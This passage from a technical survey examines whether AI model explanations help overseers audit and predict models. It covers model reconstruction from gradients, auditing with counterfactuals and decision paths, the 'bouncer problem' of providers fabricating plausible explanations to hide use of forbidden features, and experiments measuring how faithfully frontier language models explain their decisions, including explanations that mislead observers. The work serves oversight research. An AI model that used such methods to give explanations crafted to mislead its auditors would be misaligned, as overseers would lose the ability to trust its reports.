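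Stronger theorems exist for explanations with a fixed mathematical form. A gradient explanation, like gradient attribution in Pando, scores how sensitive the output is to each number in the input. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied how many gradient explanations an outsider would need to copy a company's secret model. One is enough for a linear model, which multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, because the gradient is the list of weights. An outsider who saw only outputs would need *d* queries.

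Their main theorem concerns a small neural network with *d* inputs and *h* hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network divides the input space into cells and is linear within each cell, so its gradient there is constant. The algorithm draws a random line through the space and searches along it for points where the gradient changes. At each point, the difference between the gradients on the two sides gives one hidden unit's weights, up to their sign. After finding all *h* units, the algorithm works out the signs from 2*h* ordinary outputs.

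With high probability, this recovers a network that computes the same function, using a number of queries at most proportional to *h* log *h*. With outputs alone, the number is at least proportional to *dh*. The proof assumes exact gradients, a known type of network, freely chosen inputs, and linearly independent weight vectors for the hidden units, which means there can be no more hidden units than inputs. The ordinary queries return the network's numerical output, which gives the outsider more information than a yes or no would.

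A gradient saves queries because it contains the results of about *d* of them. It consists of *d* numbers, and Milli and colleagues show that an outsider without gradients can estimate each one by changing the *d* inputs one at a time and recording the outputs. Their algorithm then takes *O*(*dh* log *h*) queries. The equal-budget test therefore depends on who computes the gradients. They save the overseer many queries if the company supplies them and each counts as one query, but most of that advantage disappears if the overseer has to use a query for each number.

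Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers, with and without gradients. A copy of a convolutional network (a standard design for images) that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy on the digits after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. For the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, on colour photographs, gradients reduced the queries needed only about tenfold. They helped very little when the outsider guessed the wrong design and tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18. The survey *SoK* (2026) calls this work the clearest demonstration that an explanation's information content matters more than whether access counts as black-box.

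An overseer may not need to copy the whole model. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied an auditor who wants to know only whether one particular feature, such as an applicant's sex, ever changes the decision. The auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in one pair out of a hundred, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding an example. Yadav and colleagues then asked whether true explanations reduce the number of queries needed.

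| Explanation | Target model | Aim | Queries with explanations | Queries without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Linear, *d* inputs | Copy the model | 1 | *d* |
| Gradient | Network with *h* hidden units | Copy the model | order of *h* log *h* | at least order of *dh* |
| Nearest counterfactual | Linear classifier | Test one feature | 1 | order of *d* log(1/ε) |
| Anchor, worst case | Linear classifier | Test one feature | order of *d* log(1/ε) | order of *d* log(1/ε) |
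| Decision path, worst case | Tree with *V* nodes | Test one feature | order of *V* | polynomial in 2^depth and *d* |

(In the last three rows, the figures without explanations are for learning the model first. The figure for trees assumes yes/no features. The tolerance ε is the share of changed pairs that the auditor is willing to miss.)

A nearest counterfactual is the closest input that gets the opposite decision. For a linear classifier, the step from the original input to the counterfactual is parallel to the weight vector. If the step leaves a feature unchanged, that feature's weight is zero, so one query is enough to find out whether the classifier uses it. This depends on the classifier being linear and the counterfactual being exactly the closest one.

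An anchor describes a box of inputs around the query that get the same decision. A true anchor can still be useless to an auditor. For example, if a lender approves an applicant with an income of 50,000, the anchor "all incomes between 50,000 and 60,000 are approved" doesn't show how far below 50,000 the threshold is. In the worst case, every anchor is like this and none of them help the auditor. Typical anchors did better in experiments with a standard set of census records, where boxes of a fixed size around each query let the auditor learn the weights to a lower error with fewer than half the queries.

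A decision path lists the tests that led to a decision in a tree, much like a faithful rationale in Pando. The auditor looks for the feature on the path and, if it is not there, changes one of the listed values to reach a different branch. In the worst case the auditor has to visit the whole tree, but trees trained on real data took far fewer queries. For a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, while random testing needed 905. For a land-cover tree with 4,196 nodes, where the feature appeared in many places, the averages were 2 and 9. Every tree in this experiment used the feature, in 3 to 57 of its nodes, so the averages describe how quickly an auditor finds a dependency that exists. To rule one out, the auditor would have to see every branch on which the feature could appear.

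*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of decision functions that are still plausible. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and anchors are uninformative when it could be any decision tree. These results are compatible with those of Milli and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues because both of those groups assume a particular, simple kind of model. Without such an assumption, an explanation of one decision barely limits the others, as with the archive model's six answers.

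### The bouncer problem

All the savings so far depend on the explanations being true. Yadav and colleagues briefly consider a provider who lies. If the provider answers every query with the decisions and explanations of a different model, no auditor can detect it by querying. If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are false, the auditor can check the explanations, but this may take more queries than they save. By the inequality the paper uses, an auditor needs about 18,400 samples to estimate, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, the share of inputs in an anchor's box that get the stated decision. By comparison, about 300 random pairs would reveal a feature that changes one decision in a hundred. Where lying is likely, Yadav and colleagues recommend auditing without the anchors.

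Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) show in *The Bouncer Problem* how easily a provider can produce such lies. They imagine a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour and tells them it is because of their shoes. A guest can confirm that the shoes are white and that entry was refused, but cannot tell whether white shoes always lead to refusal. Similarly, a company can make a decision with a model that uses a forbidden feature, then construct a second model that uses only permitted features and gives the same decision for this customer, and explain the second model. Half of all possible models that use only permitted features would do, since each either accepts or rejects any given customer. No single explanation, however detailed, can therefore prove that the real model ignores the forbidden feature.

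Several explanations can expose the lie, because the company has to invent a new model for each customer, and these models may conflict. Le Merrer and Trédan look for incoherent pairs, which are two inputs with identical permitted features but different decisions. Every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, so an exhaustive search always finds one, but is feasible only when there are few possible inputs.

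They measured how rare these pairs are with 30 small neural networks trained on a German credit dataset. Replacing one applicant's sex and marital status with another's changed the decision in 0.27% of cases, and replacing four sensitive features at once changed it in 4.25%. From these rates they calculate that a user would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99% confident that no forbidden feature affects the decision. Those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence, and about 107 to 1,704 pairs would be enough for 99%. These are still large numbers for a customer, whom the provider may block for sending too many queries, but small ones for an overseer with free access to the model.

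The search for incoherent pairs uses only decisions, so an overseer who finds one learns that a forbidden feature matters without needing an explanation. Checking the claim "this feature plays no part" therefore takes as many queries as finding out by sampling, and the explanation saves none. It may still help direct the search. For example, a guest told he was refused for wearing white shoes knows to watch for someone else in white shoes who gets in.

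### Locality

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how much data such a check needs in general. They consider applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they have received from a company they do not trust. Each explanation is a region around the applicant's input and a simple rule meant to match the model there. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the inputs in the region. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the company's explanations are bad.

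The amount of data needed to check a model's explanations depends on locality, λ, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define as the probability that a random input falls into the smallest region covered by any explanation. An auditor can test an explanation only on other inputs from its region, so if λ is one in a million, a million random applicants provide about one. They prove that for any auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time, unless the amount of data is roughly proportional to 1/λ. This holds even when each explanation claims only that everyone within a box gets the same decision. They also give a method that succeeds with an amount of data proportional to 1/λ, so this lower limit is close to exact. They prove the limit only for strict error tolerances, a very small λ, and inputs in which at least one feature varies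 continuously.

For inputs with many features, λ can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with inputs on three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, where the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. If an explanation approximates the model by a straight boundary within a ball around a point on the outer sphere, then either it is wrong on at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−*d*) of all inputs. That fraction is about one input in 20,000 with 10 features, and about one in 69 trillion with 30. They conclude that applicants who see only their own decisions and explanations can never verify the explanations in such cases, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

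Part of that access could be the freedom to choose inputs. The auditor in their theorem sees only random inputs, whereas an overseer who can query the model at will can draw them from the region an explanation covers. If the overseer can construct realistic inputs in that region, its size no longer matters, and the number of queries depends only on the rate of exceptions within it. A 95% chance of catching a false statement takes about three divided by that rate. For the statement "small downloads by employees are approved", five queries are enough if it fails for half of such requests, but about 30,000 are needed if it fails for one in 10,000.

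A statement of the whole rule avoids the locality problem because every input tests it. If 300 random queries all agree with a stated rule, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the rule is wrong on no more than 1% of inputs, however many fields the model has. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) proves that, for rules that depend on *k* fields, an overseer can check that a rule proposed by an untrusted party is nearly as accurate as the best rule of that kind, even if none fits the model exactly. The number of random examples needed grows with 2ᵏ but not with the total number of fields. The theorem assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and the untrusted party must do the long search for the right fields and answer follow-up questions. With this method, an overseer could use a model's account of its own rule without trusting it, at least for average accuracy,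 though a rule with one exception in 10,000 would still pass.

### Explanations in words

None of these theorems is about language models, and some apply to written reasons much better than others. The ten-field count and the information bound apply directly because they hold for any message. The results on gradients do not, because a gradient gives an exact number for every input and few sentences contain anything comparable. For example, "The size of the download mattered most" names one input and roughly ranks it, which could shorten a search but would not let anyone reconstruct the model.

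Counterfactuals are an intermediate case. A language model can write that it would have approved a request if an employee had made it. This gives the overseer a claimed decision on one more input, which a single query can check. But the one-query audit also requires the changed input to be the closest possible one and the model to be linear, and neither is a reasonable assumption for a language model. If the claim is true, it tells the overseer about as much as the query that would confirm it.

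Le Merrer and Trédan's argument carries over best to language models. They treat an explanation as a sentence that gives a sufficient condition for the decision, and a language model can write a sentence to fit one case more easily than a company can construct a new classifier for each customer. But incoherent pairs are weaker evidence against a language model. As Herrewijnen and colleagues pointed out, a model may decide the same input differently on separate runs, so two decisions may conflict by chance. The overseer would have to repeat each query several times before concluding that an explanation is false.

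Locality also applies to verbal rationales when their words define a region of inputs. "Refused because a contractor wanted a large download" is easy to test because it covers a quarter of all possible archive requests. The fewer conditions a rationale mentions, the more inputs can contradict it. "Refused because the requester is high-risk", however, has no clear region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg similarly exclude SHAP, a popular method that gives each feature a share of the credit for a decision, because it does not specify where its scores are supposed to hold.

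*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) suggests a check that doesn't need a region. Inputs with the same explanation should get the same decision, and an auditor can count how often they do. This takes more data the more distinct explanations the model gives, and if there are too many, nobody can verify them. A model with eight standard reasons is easy to check. A language model may phrase every reason differently, so the overseer first has to decide which sentences mean the same thing, and a mistake there can make a consistent model look inconsistent or hide a real contradiction.

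The theory closest to reasons in words is discriminative feature feedback, in which a learner predicts how to classify an example and points to an earlier example as its reason. If the prediction is wrong, a teacher names a feature that distinguishes the two. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) reports a limit on the learner's mistakes that does not depend on how many features exist, so naming the relevant feature removes the need to search for it, as in the ten-field count. This teacher knows the right answer and wants to help. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) allows the teacher to behave arbitrarily on some examples, and finds that one attempt to handle these errors gives no guarantee when the number of features is unlimited. The paper's own algorithms do give one, but only for a limited number of exceptions.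 An overseer could rely on that guarantee only after establishing how often the model's reasons are false, which again takes queries.

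## Predicting frontier models with and without their explanations

Experimenters can run the with-and-without test on a commercial language model even though nobody knows its true decision rule. Mayne and colleagues did so in January 2026 on 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and published the results at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Observers predicted all 18 models better when they could read the models' explanations. It is harder to tell how much of this improvement came from learning what each particular model based its decisions on.

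Mayne, Kang and colleagues wanted a new test because an older one had stopped working. In the older test, an experimenter adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and checks whether a model that follows the hint admits it. A model that ignores the hint passes, even if its explanations on other questions are misleading. In a blog post about their paper, the researchers say that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and that its developer, Anthropic, dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

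### Pairs of similar cases

Mayne and colleagues used seven public datasets. Six are tables in which each row describes a person by 8 to 13 features. From a short description of that person, the target model decides whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether a breast cancer came back, whether an employee will soon leave, whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, or whether a bank customer opened a term deposit. In the seventh, Moral Machines, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model decides which of two groups of people should die.

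Each test pairs a case with a counterfactual. In the six tabular datasets, the counterfactual is another row that differs in at most two features. Using real rows avoids the impossible people that edits can create, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. In Moral Machines, the two dilemmas involve the same kinds of people in different numbers. Each of the seven datasets provides 1,000 pairs, for a total of 7,000.

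For each case, the target model wrote a detailed assessment, a list of the most important factors, a confidence rating and a decision. Some prompts asked for the decision before the assessment and others asked for it afterwards. Five other language models served as observers. Each observer saw the first case, the counterfactual, and the target model's decision on the first case, and predicted the target's decision on the counterfactual, once with the explanation and once without it. Knowing the right answer would have helped the observers little, because the target models matched the recorded outcomes only 39% to 68% of the time on average.

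### Normalized simulatability gain

Without explanations, the observers predicted 72.50% of GPT-5.2's decisions correctly. With them, they predicted 82.05%. The simulatability gain is the difference, 9.55 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2 this is 9.55/27.50, or 34.7%, so the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. A value of 0 means the explanations made no difference to accuracy, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

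The table gives results for ten of the models, in percent. The last column is the share of pairs on which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
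| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Over all 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, had the highest gain, so the most capable models did not give the most useful explanations. The gain rose steadily with size within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Longer reasoning made no difference for GPT-5.2 and very little for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Explanations helped more when the target model had rated its confidence as high (11.9 points of accuracy) than as medium (10.2) or low (4.5), even though the confident decisions were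 not correct more often.

No observer could have reached 100%, because a model may decide the same case differently on another run. To find the highest possible score, Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated the score of an imaginary observer who always predicts the model's most frequent answer. This observer would have a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured gains were about 35%. Most of the shortfall therefore isn't due to variation between runs. It could come from explanations that leave out what mattered, or from observers that fail to apply them.

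Faithful rationales in Pando also removed about a third of the observer's errors, but that observer had already seen ten decisions. The observer in this experiment had seen only one, so it had much more left to learn. The similar figures therefore do not show that frontier models explain themselves as truthfully as models trained to do so.

The measure also depends on how predictable the model already is. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that brings a model's behaviour into line with the rules it states. When the training changed the behaviour, the accuracy of an observer that never saw the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which lowered the normalized gain. An overseer would welcome a more predictable model, and so should look at accuracy with and without the rules as well as the normalized gain.

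### Explanations that mislead

The average combines very different results across datasets. Explanations removed 42.8% of the observers' errors on diabetes but only 6.0% on Moral Machines. For six of the ten open models, the explanations of moral choices made predictions significantly worse. Observers who read Gemma 3 12B's explanations on these dilemmas made about 30% more errors than observers who did not (normalized gain −30.4%, 95% confidence interval −44.9% to −17.4%).

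Mayne and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from these differences because the datasets also differ in difficulty and features. But they again found low gains on questions about social stereotypes, 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Earlier research had also found models less faithful on ethical questions.

They call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened on 5.8% to 15.1% of pairs, depending on the model. In one Moral Machines dilemma, a car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that it is generally better to stay on course than to swerve into people. When the men and women traded places, it chose to swerve. Both decisions spared the women, but the explanation never mentioned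 gender. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its decision in the same way.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged, mainly because of her occupation, that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000. It judged that a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education did not. Its explanation of the first answer covered the pay gap between men and women but not race or marital status. Race and marital status both differed between the two women, so this pair does not show which one mattered.

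Mayne and colleagues tested whether models hide their use of sensitive features, as such examples might suggest. They compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a given feature differed between the two cases and when it did not. The ratio of the first rate to the second was about 1 for race, sex and age in the income data, 1.3 for occupation, and 1.8 for radiation therapy in the cancer data. They conclude that the models mostly struggled to express how they used features relevant to the task, and were not covering up social bias. The ratios are averages, so they do not rule out concealment in individual examples like the two above.

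The share of highly misleading explanations probably overstates how often an explanation caused the error. The definition requires all five observers to be wrong with the explanation, but it does not require any of them to be right without it. Some errors are also due to chance. The ceiling for Qwen 3 32B implies that about 6% of its recorded decisions were not its usual ones, and no explanation could have helped an observer predict those unless it showed that the choice was close. In another dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. That may have been true, but the test has only one decision per case, so it cannot confirm this.

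### Another model's explanation of the same decision

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible text about the first case would have helped the observers. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision on that case. If the target model has some knowledge of how it decides, its own explanation should be more useful than the replacement.

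| Family of the target model | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The gains are normalized, and the differences are in percentage points of normalized gain, calculated before rounding.)

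In every family, a model's own explanations led to better predictions of its answers than another model's explanations did, and all five confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her company. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time there, while Sonnet cited a low salary in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from that model's explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

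But the advantage of the target model's own explanations is small. The other models' explanations delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on the target model having written the text. Without explanations, the observers were wrong on somewhat under 30% of pairs, so a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in normalized gain amounts to roughly half a point to just over one point of accuracy.

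Two things could account for this. Models trained on similar text may make decisions about heart disease or staff turnover for similar reasons, so that one model's explanation partly describes another's decisions. Or an explanation may help in a way that has little to do with any model's reasons, for instance by making the observer more likely to expect the same decision again. Swapping explanations cannot distinguish these possibilities, because in either case another model's explanation would work nearly as well as the model's own.

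The remaining advantage also does not establish that a model can observe its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues considered whether it came from the hidden reasoning that many of these models write before they answer. The Gemma models do not reason in this way and still had an advantage, and the researchers take this as evidence of introspection. In their blog post, they also suggest a simpler explanation, that models learned facts about themselves during training. An even simpler one is that the advantage may come from a model's general assumptions. If GPT-5.2 treats new employees as likely to leave, that assumption will influence both its decisions and what it writes about staff turnover, so the two will agree without any introspection.

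*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly distinguishes privileged access to information about oneself from second-order computation, which is roughly computation about one's own processing. A model trained to predict its own answers could succeed by silently working out the answer and reporting on it. It would have information an outsider lacks, without any insight into how it reached the answer.

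Mayne and colleagues go further in their conclusion and claim that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from the model's inputs and outputs. The experiment did not test this, because the models that supplied the replacement explanations were explaining their own decisions and had not studied the target model's. Another model that had read fifty of GPT-5.2's decisions about employees might have noticed the importance of short tenure and described it just as well. An overseer would want to compare the target model's self-explanations with explanations based on that model's past decisions.

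### Expecting a change where there is none

The observers often predicted that the target model would change its decision between the two cases when it did not, perhaps because asking about an altered case suggests that the alteration matters. Part of the gain from explanations came from reducing this error, whose rate fell by roughly half for three observers and by about a third for the other two.

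| Observer | False changes without | False changes with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Share *u* that would account for the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 38.8 | 20.4 | 65.0 | 76.9 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4 | 18.2 | 66.9 | 77.8 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9 | 14.5 | 68.2 | 79.5 | 73 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.0 | 13.2 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2 | 11.8 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 89 |

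(All figures are percentages. The last column is a calculation from the others and does not appear in the paper.)

Let *u* be the share of pairs on which the target model's decision stayed the same, *f* the drop in the rate of false changes, and *c* the improvement on pairs where the decision did change. Then

gain = *u* · *f* + (1 − *u*) · *c*.

When Qwen3-32B is the observer, *f* is 18.4 points and the gain is 11.9. If *u* is 65%, the first term accounts for the entire gain, so explanations did not help this observer detect real changes. If *u* is higher, explanations must have made it worse at detecting them. Even if *u* is only 50%, the first term accounts for 56% to 79% of the gain, depending on the observer.

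The paper does not report *u*. The published error rates rule out values above about 90% but little else. *u* is probably high, because the two cases differ in at most two features out of 8 to 13. If Mayne and colleagues are right that the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, almost always chose the same answer throughout a dataset, *u* must be very high for that model. An observer who repeated the model's previous decision would then have been right nearly every time. The actual observers were right 65.7% of the time without explanations and 69.5% with them.

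Mayne and colleagues interpret the bias as favourable to the explanations. They argue that explanations correct the observer's own mistakes, so accuracy with the explanation is a better guide to faithfulness than the gain in accuracy. This argument is partly persuasive. An explanation that names short tenure as the decisive factor gives an observer good reason to expect the same decision when only the employee's education differs, and a faithful explanation should lead to correct predictions of this kind.

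However, a long defence of the first decision could also persuade the observer to predict the same decision again, whatever reasons it contained. Accuracy with the explanation does not distinguish this effect from learning from the reasons, and the paper gives no score for an observer who always predicts no change. If GPT-5.2 kept its decision on 82% of pairs, that observer would have matched the 82.05% scored by observers who read explanations. The replacement explanations defended the same decision, so this effect could also account for their success.

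More capable observers made fewer false changes and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 to 12 for the others. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash cover about 19,700 pairs, while those for the other three cover about 122,000. Still, an overseer with a strong observer should probably expect a smaller benefit than the average across all five.

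### One answered case as the baseline

Observers without the explanation had seen only one decision by the target model, and an overseer would normally see more before judging a model. The experiment tested whether adding an explanation improves predictions, but not whether it improves them more than an equal budget of further decisions would.

Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the observer sees only the counterfactual and knows nothing about the target model's behaviour. Compared with this baseline, seeing a decision together with its explanation improved predictions of all six Qwen 3 models. The improvement was largest for Qwen 3 0.6B, whose explanations had been the least useful in the main test. Observers presumably learned most of what they did about this model from the decision itself, and the paper remarks that they can learn a lot from its decisions without explanations.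 An equal-budget test would need a baseline that gives the observer more information than the standard one, but this baseline gives less.

How many extra queries an explanation should be compared with depends on what the overseer is short of. The Qwen 3 models' explanations averaged 135 words, about as long as three or four patient descriptions combined. If the overseer is mainly short of reading time, an explanation should be compared with three or four more answered cases. Those cases would have a good chance of correcting the observers' most common mistake, which was expecting the target model's decision to change when it didn't, because an observer who saw the same decision on several similar patients would soon stop expecting a change.

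An overseer who chose the extra cases could learn more. For the employee whom GPT-5.2 expected to leave, one query that lengthened only the employee's tenure would have shown whether that change could reverse the decision. Without the explanation to suggest tenure among the eleven features, the overseer might have had to change several others first, so the explanation could save queries, as in the ten-field count.

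The missing comparison would not be hard to run. The method for building the pairs already groups each row with up to ten similar ones, so an experimenter could show the observer the target model's decisions on a few of these instead of the explanation. Explanations might still help more, since they were most useful close to the original case, and for Qwen 3 32B their benefit shrank as the counterfactuals went from differing in one feature to differing in as many as five. But decisions on similar rows are also most informative about nearby cases, so the comparison would test both methods where they are most useful.

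### Rationales, reasoning traces and attributions

Mayne and colleagues also tested observers who saw a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer, in place of the explanation it wrote for a reader. They did this for the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning is available. The explanations led to better predictions for every Qwen 3 model. The reasoning averaged 722 words, over five times the length of the explanations, so observers may have had trouble finding the relevant part. The prompt for the explanations had also asked directly for the most important factors.

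*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a June 2026 paper by Hong and Roth, seems to support the opposite conclusion. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a counterfactual, which was a second question about the same passage. Hong and Roth compared the models' own rationales with feature attributions, which a separate algorithm computes by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. To make the attributions readable, they put the most influential sentence or word into a fixed phrase about what the model relied on. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, in how often GPT-5-mini predicted the exact answer.

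| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

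The chain of thought was the most useful text here, and explanations written after the answer added little. This does not contradict the Qwen 3 result, because the two chains of thought are very different. Hong and Roth asked for concise steps that cite the passage and got about 33 words, while the Qwen 3 models wrote hundreds of words of reasoning with no instruction to tidy it up. Length cannot explain why the chain of thought was more useful than the other explanations in the table, which had 21 to 26 words. An overseer can conclude that the form of a self-explanation matters a great deal, but not that reasoning written first is always better.

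The attributions helped even though the target model did not write them. For Llama, the most influential sentence gave a gain of 16.9 points, compared with only 4.5 for a randomly chosen sentence from the passage, so the algorithm had found something relevant. Hong and Roth infer that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. But the version with an added word contained the same sentence and was only about half as useful for Llama, so the observer was evidently reacting to the wording as well. With DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the gain from the most influential sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the chain of thought still gave 17.9. Gains like these depend partly on the observer, which, as Poché and colleagues warn, can bypass the explanation.

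It is also unclear whether the observer was learning about the model or about the passage. According to the paper, the observer saw the original input, which includes the passage, but the printed prompts contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the observer did not see the passage, a quoted sentence or a step-by-step summary would have supplied facts it needed to answer the second question. One published example is consistent with this. The second question asks when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and without the explanation the observer guessed 1890. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with it the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. This is close to label leakage, because the chain of thought directly settles the second question.

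Hong and Roth also measured what explanations contribute by training a small model to imitate each target model, with or without the target's explanations as extra training material. They tested the small model without showing it any explanations, so leakage in the test itself could not produce any gains. Influential sentences no longer helped, but chains of thought improved exact predictions of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3.

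Hong and Roth then gave the observer one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model. Each target model was easiest to predict from its own reasoning, but the other models' reasoning provided 87% to 94% of the gain on average. Mayne and colleagues found almost the same proportion in their swap, which used different models and a different task. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from reasoning about the task that would apply to any of the models, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

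## Language-model predictors that answer without using the explanation

In the experiments on frontier models, other language models made the predictions because they are cheaper and faster than people. But a language model can also predict from what it already knows. For example, a predictor that can recognise an angry message can guess how a classifier will label it without learning anything about that classifier. If explanations barely change the predictor's score, either they contained nothing useful or the predictor didn't use them, and the score alone doesn't show which.

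### What observers predict from class names

Poché and colleagues studied this problem in September 2026 by repeating and extending *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), an automated test of explanations for text classifiers. Their target models were six existing classifiers that sort film reviews by sentiment, biographies by occupation, news stories by subject and short messages by emotion. Two of the datasets have 28 classes, so they used three classes at a time, choosing ones the classifier tended to confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. Four open language models with 8 to 15 billion parameters served as observers. In each run, an observer read one of seven prompts and then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 texts.

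| Prompt | 20 other texts with the classifier's decisions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | no | none |
| Examples | yes | none |
| Class concepts | no | concepts for each class |
| Examples and class concepts | yes | concepts for each class |
| Examples and all concepts | yes | concepts for each class and each example |
| Attributions | yes | the words that most influenced each decision |
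| Rationales | yes | a written reason for each decision |

(All seven prompts describe the task and name the classes. A concept is a direction in the classifier's internal activations, which an algorithm labels with the words that activate it most.)

Like Hase and Bansal, Poché and colleagues balanced the test, choosing texts so that the classifier was right about half of them and wrong about the other half. If an observer matches a share *r* of the classifier's correct decisions and a share *w* of its errors, its score is

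½*r* + ½*w*.

An observer that always names the correct class has *r* = 1 and *w* = 0, so it scores 0.5. To score 0.7, even an observer with *r* = 1 must reproduce 40% of the classifier's errors.

Observers given only the class names, with no information about the classifier, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, most likely because some texts mislead both. A surgeon's biography that mostly describes seeing patients, for example, may look like a physician's to any reader. Some of the datasets' labels may also be wrong, in which case the classifier's "error" is the sensible answer.

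On the IMDB film reviews, the observers' knowledge lowered the score instead. Given only the class names, all four observers named the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time. But they agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time whatever the prompt contained, so neither examples nor explanations taught them to predict its mistakes.

### Small gains from explanations

Concept explanations generally raised the scores of three of the four observers by one to three percentage points over the same prompt without them. Attributions produced a statistically significant gain only for Qwen-3.5-9B, and rationales produced none. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest observer, scored lower with every kind of explanation. The gains were clearest on the emotion dataset with the most easily confused classes, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. The observers scored lower there without explanations,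 so they had more room to improve.

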